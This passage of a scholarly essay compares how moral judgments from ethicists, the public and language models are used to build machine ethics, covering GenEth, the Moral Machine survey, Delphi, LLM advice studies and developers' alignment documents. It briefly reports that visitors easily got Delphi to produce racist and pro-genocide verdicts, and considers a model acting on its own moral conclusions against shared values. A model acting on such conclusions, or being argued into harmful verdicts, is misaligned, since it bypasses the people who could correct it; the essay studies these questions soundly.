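| If a person believes that | she should also accept that |
|---|---|
| an embryo has the same moral status as a child from fertilisation | fourteen days is already too long, and so is any fertility treatment that discards spare embryos |
| only a being that can feel has moral status | neither fourteen nor twenty-eight days marks an important change, because the capacity for pain develops much later |
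| an embryo gains its status when it can no longer become twins | there is a reason to stop at about fourteen days, but no special reason to stop at twenty-eight |
| an embryo's status grows gradually | research needs a stronger justification each day, and any exact limit is partly a convention |

A reader may find that her view has more unwelcome implications than she expected. Someone who opposes all embryo research but has had children by in vitro fertilisation might revise her judgment of one or the other. Mintz-Woo adds that comparing theories can make one look better, because an unwelcome implication counts less against it if every rival shares it.

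Mintz-Woo thinks this gives the public more influence than de-Shalit's method does, since a philosopher who collects people's judgments can still reject them. But philosophers keep some influence. They choose which implications to mention, and the experiments on order suggest that it may matter which ones readers see first. He thinks a philosopher may defend her own view if others will argue for the alternatives, but should present a range of views if nobody else will. The latter is good advice for a commission with only one philosopher.

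The proposal also depends on philosophers writing clearly and on people having access to their work and wanting to read it. Mintz-Woo admits that public philosophy is so piecemeal that readers have little chance to compare whole theories. He also accepts that philosophy has less to offer people whose values no philosopher has considered. Those who objected to embryo research before anyone spoke of a special status would have been in that position, and open interviews like Wolff and de-Shalit's would probably have served them better.

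Finally, Mintz-Woo describes how individuals can form their own moral beliefs, and says he is not offering a procedure for making policy. Two people may understand all the drawbacks in the table and still weigh them differently, so one would stop the research at fourteen days and the other at twenty-eight. Each can keep her own view, but Parliament has to choose one limit for laboratories to follow.

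## Whose moral judgments machines should be built on

Engineers face a choice much like Parliament's. Before a robot can remind patients to take their medicine, someone has to decide how hard it should press a patient who refuses, and every copy of the robot will then behave the same way. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to base such decisions on moral judgments collected from other people. Some have asked ethicists, and others anyone who visits a website. The companies that make language models, the programs behind chatbots, collect judgments from both groups and sometimes from the models themselves.

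These designs also differ in who can correct them. A doctor who misjudges a case may hear about it from a colleague the next day, but a mistake in a machine's principles can affect thousands of people before anyone finds its source.

### Learning a principle from ethicists

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson relied on the judgments of ethicists. In 2006, they and Chris Armen described MedEthEx, a prototype adviser for health workers based on Beauchamp and Childress's principles of medical ethics. It dealt with a single dilemma, in which a competent patient refuses a treatment that would help him and the health worker must accept his decision or try again to change his mind. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) extended the method to other fields. They argued that a consensus of ethicists should determine the principles that guide machines,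 and that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

An ethicist using GenEth describes a case, names the features that matter, and scores how far each option satisfies or violates the duty connected with each feature. She also marks which option ethicists agree is better. The software then looks for the most general rule that picks the better option in every case entered so far.

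Suppose a man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because he has an irrational fear that all medicines kill. Ethicists agree that the staff should try again to persuade him. Now suppose a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion that she needs to survive, because of a conviction she has held for decades. Ethicists agree that the staff should accept her decision. If they had given the two cases the same scores, the software would detect a contradiction, since an option can't be right in one case and wrong in another that is ethically identical. The ethicists would then have to withdraw one verdict or find a difference between the cases. The difference might be that the woman's refusal is fully her own and the man's is not, so pressing her would show less respect for autonomy than pressing him. The cases would then be scored like this, using invented numbers:

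| Patient and option | Respect for autonomy | Prevention of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Frightened man: try again | −1 | +2 |
| Frightened man: accept his decision | +1 | −2 |
| Jehovah's Witness: try again | −2 | +2 |
| Jehovah's Witness: accept her decision | +2 | −2 |

GenEth compares options by subtracting one option's scores from the other's. For the man, trying again is 2 points worse on autonomy and 4 points better on preventing harm. For the woman, accepting her decision is 4 points better on autonomy and 4 points worse on preventing harm. One rule that fits both verdicts is to prefer an option if it is at least 3 points better on autonomy, or if it is no more than 3 points worse on either duty.

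The rule also applies to patients the ethicists never discussed. Someone with the man's fear of medicines refuses a cream for a mild rash, so trying again is 2 points worse on autonomy and only 2 points better on preventing harm. Both options pass the second half of the rule, so the rule ranks neither above the other. The ethicists have to add another case to settle the matter.

An advantage of this design is that people can see why the machine did what it did. They can trace a recommendation to part of the rule and the cases behind it, then dispute the verdict on one of those cases. The process is somewhat like reflective equilibrium, because a new case can change the rule and a contradiction can lead the ethicists to reconsider a verdict.

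But the rule is limited by the cases the ethicists supply. GenEth produced a rule with five clauses from six cases about when a car should take control from its driver. One clause ranks an option higher if it keeps the car better in its lane, and another ranks an option higher if it better protects people from harm. Suppose the driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child. Steering the car back satisfies the first of these clauses and leaving the driver in control satisfies the second, so the rule ranks each option above the other. Anderson and Anderson accept that six cases can't cover everything a car might meet. One more case would probably fix this fault, but someone has to think of it first.

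To test GenEth's rules, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 questions from four fields. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88 per cent) matched the rules. One of the five worked on the project and agreed with the rules every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112 (85 per cent). GenEth had learned its rules from about 60 per cent of the cases in the test, so agreement on those mainly shows that other ethicists share the project's verdicts. Still, a majority of the five agreed with the rules on every question. They disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind, the dilemma the Andersons had started with.

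Agreement among ethicists is some evidence that the rules are right, but less than the percentages suggest if the ethicists learned their views from the same books. In their part of *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the Andersons call it unfair to reject the whole field because people can't agree about a few extreme dilemmas, when many machines, such as the robot they were developing to assist elderly people, mostly face less dramatic ones. This is a fair defense of the robot. But if machines act only where ethicists agree, laypeople would agree in many of those cases too, and then it matters little that the judgments came from ethicists.

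### Forty million answers about driverless cars

The Moral Machine, a website that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016, collected moral judgments from the public. Visitors chose who should die when a driverless car could not avoid killing someone. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, with over 40 million data points from people around the world. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contrasts the site's reliance on the wisdom of the crowd with GenEth's reliance on expert review.

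By then, a German government commission had considered some of the same questions. Its fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and managers from two car companies, and a former constitutional judge chaired it. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), set out twenty rules. The ninth strictly prohibits any distinction between potential victims based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

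| Preference in the Moral Machine survey, strongest first | The German commission's position |
|---|---|
| Humans over animals | Agrees |
| More lives over fewer | Allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries, but forbids offsetting one victim against another |
| Young over old | Forbids it |
| Law-abiding people over law-breakers | Has no rule specifically about this |
| High social status over low | Forbids it, if status is a personal feature |
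| People of healthy weight over overweight people | Forbids it |
| Women over men | Forbids it |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Partly agrees, since those who create the risk must not sacrifice those who don't |
| Staying on course over swerving | Has no rule specifically about this |

The sharpest conflict is over age. Awad and colleagues named the preference for saving the young as one of three strong preferences that could serve as building blocks for machine ethics. The commission understands this public intuition and has the concept needed to express it, but forbids programmers to act on it.

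Savulescu and colleagues point out that picking the strongest preferences is harder than it sounds. In the group of mostly Asian countries, people cared more about sparing the law-abiding than about sparing the young. In a group of mostly Central and South American countries, the preference for people of high status was nearly as strong as the preference for the young. The Moral Machine team had also already screened the public's judgments by deciding what to ask. It never asked whether a car should spare people of the driver's own race or religion. Smaller studies have found that some people discriminate by race in trolley cases, so the survey might well have found such preferences if it had asked.

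The philosopher John Harris found it "outrageous in the extreme" that preferences gathered in this way might decide who lives. But in Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the Moral Machine team claims a "modest yet valuable" role for such surveys, and compares its own to opinion polls and public comment periods.

Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell (2019), in *From public preferences to ethical policy*, took a position between these two. In their early version of collective reflective equilibrium, public preferences count only after screening for bias, and only as far as they match major ethical theories. The preference for saving women over men seems to fail this test, because it is hard to name a major theory that supports it. The preference for saving the young is harder to judge. A utilitarian may count the extra years a child could live,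 while someone who thinks everyone has an equal claim to be saved will not, and neither needs to be biased. A better defence of the commission's ban is that a state which licenses cars should not rank its citizens, even if most of them would accept the ranking.

The commission also doubted that anyone could program a car to make such choices properly. A driver who kills one person to save several breaks German law, but a court that looks at everything she faced may decide that she was not culpable. The commission thought that such judgments, which people make afterwards about a particular situation, can't readily become general instructions in advance, and the Dreyfuses would have agreed.

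Another possibility is to let owners choose their cars' settings. Savulescu and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which 76 per cent of respondents said that a car should save the most lives. Respondents also rated their willingness to buy various cars on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and about 50 for a car that would protect them and their families. In 1951, Rawls excluded verdicts from which the judge stands to gain, and a buyer who wants to survive a crash is clearly such a judge. If owners chose the settings, manufacturers would be building in the judgments Rawls excluded.

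### Delphi and Rawls's procedure

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, a program that gives a moral verdict on almost any situation a user types in. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, put it on a public website that October. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also easily got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days.

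In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain the thinking behind Delphi, a language model they trained on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. The judgments came mainly from educated, white Americans doing paid online work. Delphi's verdicts often depend on context. For example, it calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

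Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on situations they had kept out of its training, and its verdicts matched the workers' 92.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4's verdicts, from a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2023, matched 79.5 per cent of the time. Delphi was therefore better at predicting these workers' answers, on which GPT-4 had not been trained. Where GPT-4 disagreed with the workers, the workers may have been wrong.

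Jiang and colleagues trace their approach to Rawls's *Outline*. On their reading, Rawls imagined presenting moral scenarios to various people and finding patterns in their judgments, which was impractical until researchers could collect judgments online and train large models on them. They wanted to learn from people at large rather than from moral authorities, partly so that researchers would rely less on their own moral judgment.

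Rawls would have excluded many of the judgments that Delphi learned from, because the workers typically judged a short description of a situation and could not ask for more details. He also wanted principles that an ordinary person could understand and criticise. A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, so nobody can read out Delphi's principles and ask competent judges whether they accept them. This makes three of Rawls's four tests for a principle very hard to apply.

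Jiang and colleagues, who include the philosopher Regina Rini, acknowledge that Delphi completes only half of reflective equilibrium, because it learns from judgments but has no principles to correct them. To find out what this leaves uncorrected, they combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of the statements, and about 6 per cent of those that described people by wealth or class. Jiang and colleagues then collected new judgments on subjects that Delphi had handled badly in public, including race and genocide. A revised version, also trained on these judgments, rejected 0.7 per cent of the statements.

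To count the rejections as errors, Jiang and colleagues had to assume that all these people have the same rights, whatever the workers thought. That assumption is hard to dispute, but it came from the researchers' own moral judgment, not from the crowd.

They also built a hybrid system that combines moral principles with Delphi's judgments, even when the two conflict. If a user asks about committing genocide to create jobs, the software breaks the question into parts. It collects verdicts on the parts from Delphi and from ten moral rules based on the work of philosopher Bernard Gert, such as the rule against killing. It then looks for the overall verdict that satisfies the most logical connections between these verdicts. This is closer to reflective equilibrium, because the software can discard a verdict from Delphi that conflicts with the rest. But the ten rules stay the same no matter how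 many of Delphi's verdicts they contradict.

### Averages and dissenters

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole project. They recall a contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight came very close, but argue that morality is different because the answer to a moral question can't be measured. An average of moral opinions tends to reflect the status quo. In parts of Europe, for instance, most people hold hostile views about Roma, and a program trained on their judgments could learn that hostility.

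Their conclusion holds even if moral questions have right answers, because averaging cancels out scattered errors in guesses about an ox's weight but not a prejudice that most people share.

Talat and colleagues also deny that Delphi merely describes opinion. When it responds "it's wrong", it gives the user a verdict rather than a statistic. Designers could instead have the program report that, say, 72 per cent of American workers thought an act wrong. But as Talat and colleagues observe, a tool for describing opinion must be judged against ordinary surveys and the other methods social scientists already use.

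Their most serious complaint is that nobody can argue with such a system. The workers don't know which new verdicts the program will produce from their answers, and a user who disagrees with a verdict can't find anyone who holds that view and could defend it. An ethicist who supplied a case to GenEth could at least explain her judgment.

A program that always gives the most probable answer will leave out unusual intuitions, such as the objection to breeding contented blind hens. Suppose 95 out of 100 workers call the breeding acceptable and 5 call it wrong. The program will call it acceptable every time. It may still assign a probability of 5 per cent to the answer "wrong", and designers could show that figure to users. Users would then learn that some people object, but not that the objectors think the farmer should have changed the shed instead of the bird, because the workers gave verdicts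 without reasons.

GenEth could lose the same intuition in another way. If the ethicists score only pain and injury, the contented blind flock scores better, and no contradiction appears unless one of them insists that the breeding is wrong. The software would then require the group to look for a missing feature, which is what the people who objected to the hens needed. But Anderson and Anderson want only verdicts on which ethicists agree, so the other ethicists' disagreement would probably keep the case out.

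### Good advice and correct advice

Delphi needed a special collection of moral judgments, whereas today's language models learn much of what they express about morality from ordinary text, and then from further training on examples, human ratings and written principles. They can give reasons as well as verdicts, and many people find the reasons persuasive.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They gave the model dilemmas from the column and asked Americans to rate both sets of advice. On average, participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

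The ratings are good evidence of what readers like, but much weaker evidence of which adviser was right. Suppose 70 per cent of readers are mistaken about whether a woman may read her teenage son's messages, and everybody approves of advice that matches their own opinion. An adviser who repeats the majority view will please 70 per cent of readers, and one who gives the correct answer will please 30 per cent. Real readers are more open-minded than this, and good advice sometimes changes their minds. Even so, a high rating for correctness shows that the advice seemed correct to people who were in no better position to know than the person who wrote in.

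In another 2025 study, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to several models and to a sample of Americans. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could change when the researchers reworded a question to reverse what "no" meant. Companies have since replaced these models, and newer ones may be more consistent. But a model can give a thoughtful answer to each version of a question and still contradict itself, and a reader who sees only one version won't notice.

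Researchers can assess models against standards set by experts instead of popular opinion. For *MoReBench* (2025), Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues collected 1,000 moral scenarios, and experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about them. A model might earn credit for noticing who would be harmed or for weighing two duties against each other, and lose credit for recommending something dangerous. The test measures reasoning rather than verdicts because the researchers accept that several conclusions may be defensible. They found that models' scores on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict their scores on *MoReBench*, and that models reasoned better within some moral theories than others.

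This tests what Mintz-Woo calls weak expertise, and it doesn't require an agreed list of correct answers. But a model can meet every criterion and still reach the wrong conclusion. Its answer can also include a point that none of the experts thought of. If the criteria for the blind hens covered pain, injury and natural behaviour, a model would get no credit for including the question of why the farmer didn't improve the shed, though that would be the most useful part of its answer.

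In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish moral performance, or giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, or giving them based on morally relevant considerations. The distinction resembles Kant's between a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty and one who does so out of self-interest. This matters in practice for machines because one that gives good answers for irrelevant reasons is likely to go wrong in unfamiliar cases, where its designers have no examples to check it against.

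### What developers ask of experts, the public and models

In August 2025, OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, a report on a survey of more than a thousand people around the world. Participants ranked possible answers to contentious requests, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The rankings largely agreed with the Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages, postponed other changes and rejected the rest, so the public's role was advisory. People who disliked every answer could only rank them from bad to worse, so what they said in their own words could be more informative than their choices, as in Wolff and de-Shalit's interviews.

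Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives more weight to the models' own judgment. In January 2026, after consulting outside experts and earlier Claude models, it published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values it wants the models to have. Anthropic writes that it cares less about a model's ethical theorising than about its skill in handling real situations. This emphasis on skill is close to the Dreyfuses' idea of expertise. Anthropic also wants the model to treat moral questions as open and to adjust its principles and intuitions in light of each other.

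That is nearly a description of reflective equilibrium. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Matthew Brophy (2025) had argued that an earlier training method, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, resembles wide reflective equilibrium but leaves out an important part, because the answers seldom lead to changes in the principles. The constitution partly meets this criticism by encouraging the model to question a principle that gives the wrong result, but only Anthropic can revise the document itself.

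Consulting the models raises the same problem as consulting Helen about utilitarianism. If Anthropic trains a model on a document and the model then approves of it, the approval may come from the training. Anthropic acknowledges this and does not treat the approval as strong evidence that the document is right. A model's objection would be more informative, as Helen's would have been if she had refused to push the man. But if the same model objects in ten thousand conversations, those objections are no more independent of each other than the answers of the five ethicists who repeated their teacher's.

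### Letting a machine revise its principles

A machine that could never revise its principles would follow them even when they were wrong, as Huck would have done if he had obeyed his conscience and turned Jim in. But if it could revise them freely, it might adopt worse principles and mistake them for better ones, like the young man who spends a year among extremists and believes he finally sees clearly. Millions of people talk to these models, and some will try to argue a model into something terrible.

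Anthropic's constitution lists a few things the model must never do, such as helping someone make weapons capable of mass killing. These prohibitions resemble Rawls's provisional fixed points, except that the model may not abandon them, however convincing an argument seems. In other matters, if the model's conclusions seriously conflict with values that most people share, it should take this as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. It may reach unusual moral conclusions and argue for them openly, but it should normally behave conventionally.

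It makes sense to treat arguing for a moral conclusion differently from acting on it. Suppose a model's reasoning leads it to reject a widely shared moral value on 100 occasions, and it is mistaken on 95 of them. If it acts on its conclusions, it does wrong 95 times and right 5 times. If it silently drops them, nobody learns from the 5 good ones. If it explains them and leaves the decision to people, they have a chance to recognise the 5 and reject the others. The lone doctor did roughly this when she proposed to her colleagues that patients are entitled to know what is wrong with them.

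The arrangement depends on who hears the model's objections. In a society like Huck's, a model that behaved conventionally would have helped Miss Watson get Jim back, and most of the people who heard its objections would have thought that Jim belonged to her. Anthropic's appeal to broadly shared values offers some protection, because care, fairness and respect all count in Jim's favour. But Huck's neighbours would have said that they believed in these too, even though they didn't think they owed them to Jim.

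Companies could make it more likely that somebody notices by recording the cases in which a model's judgment keeps conflicting with its written principles, even when the question is reworded. People outside the company could then examine those cases. The group should include some people who are affected by the decision or know the practice well. For the blind hens, it might include the poultry vet, an egg farmer and the ethicist who couldn't reconcile her objection with her other judgments. They might decide that the model was repeating a common prejudice against tampering with nature, or find the complaint about the shed and add it to the principles. Either way, the company should publish the reason so that people who disagree can argue against it.
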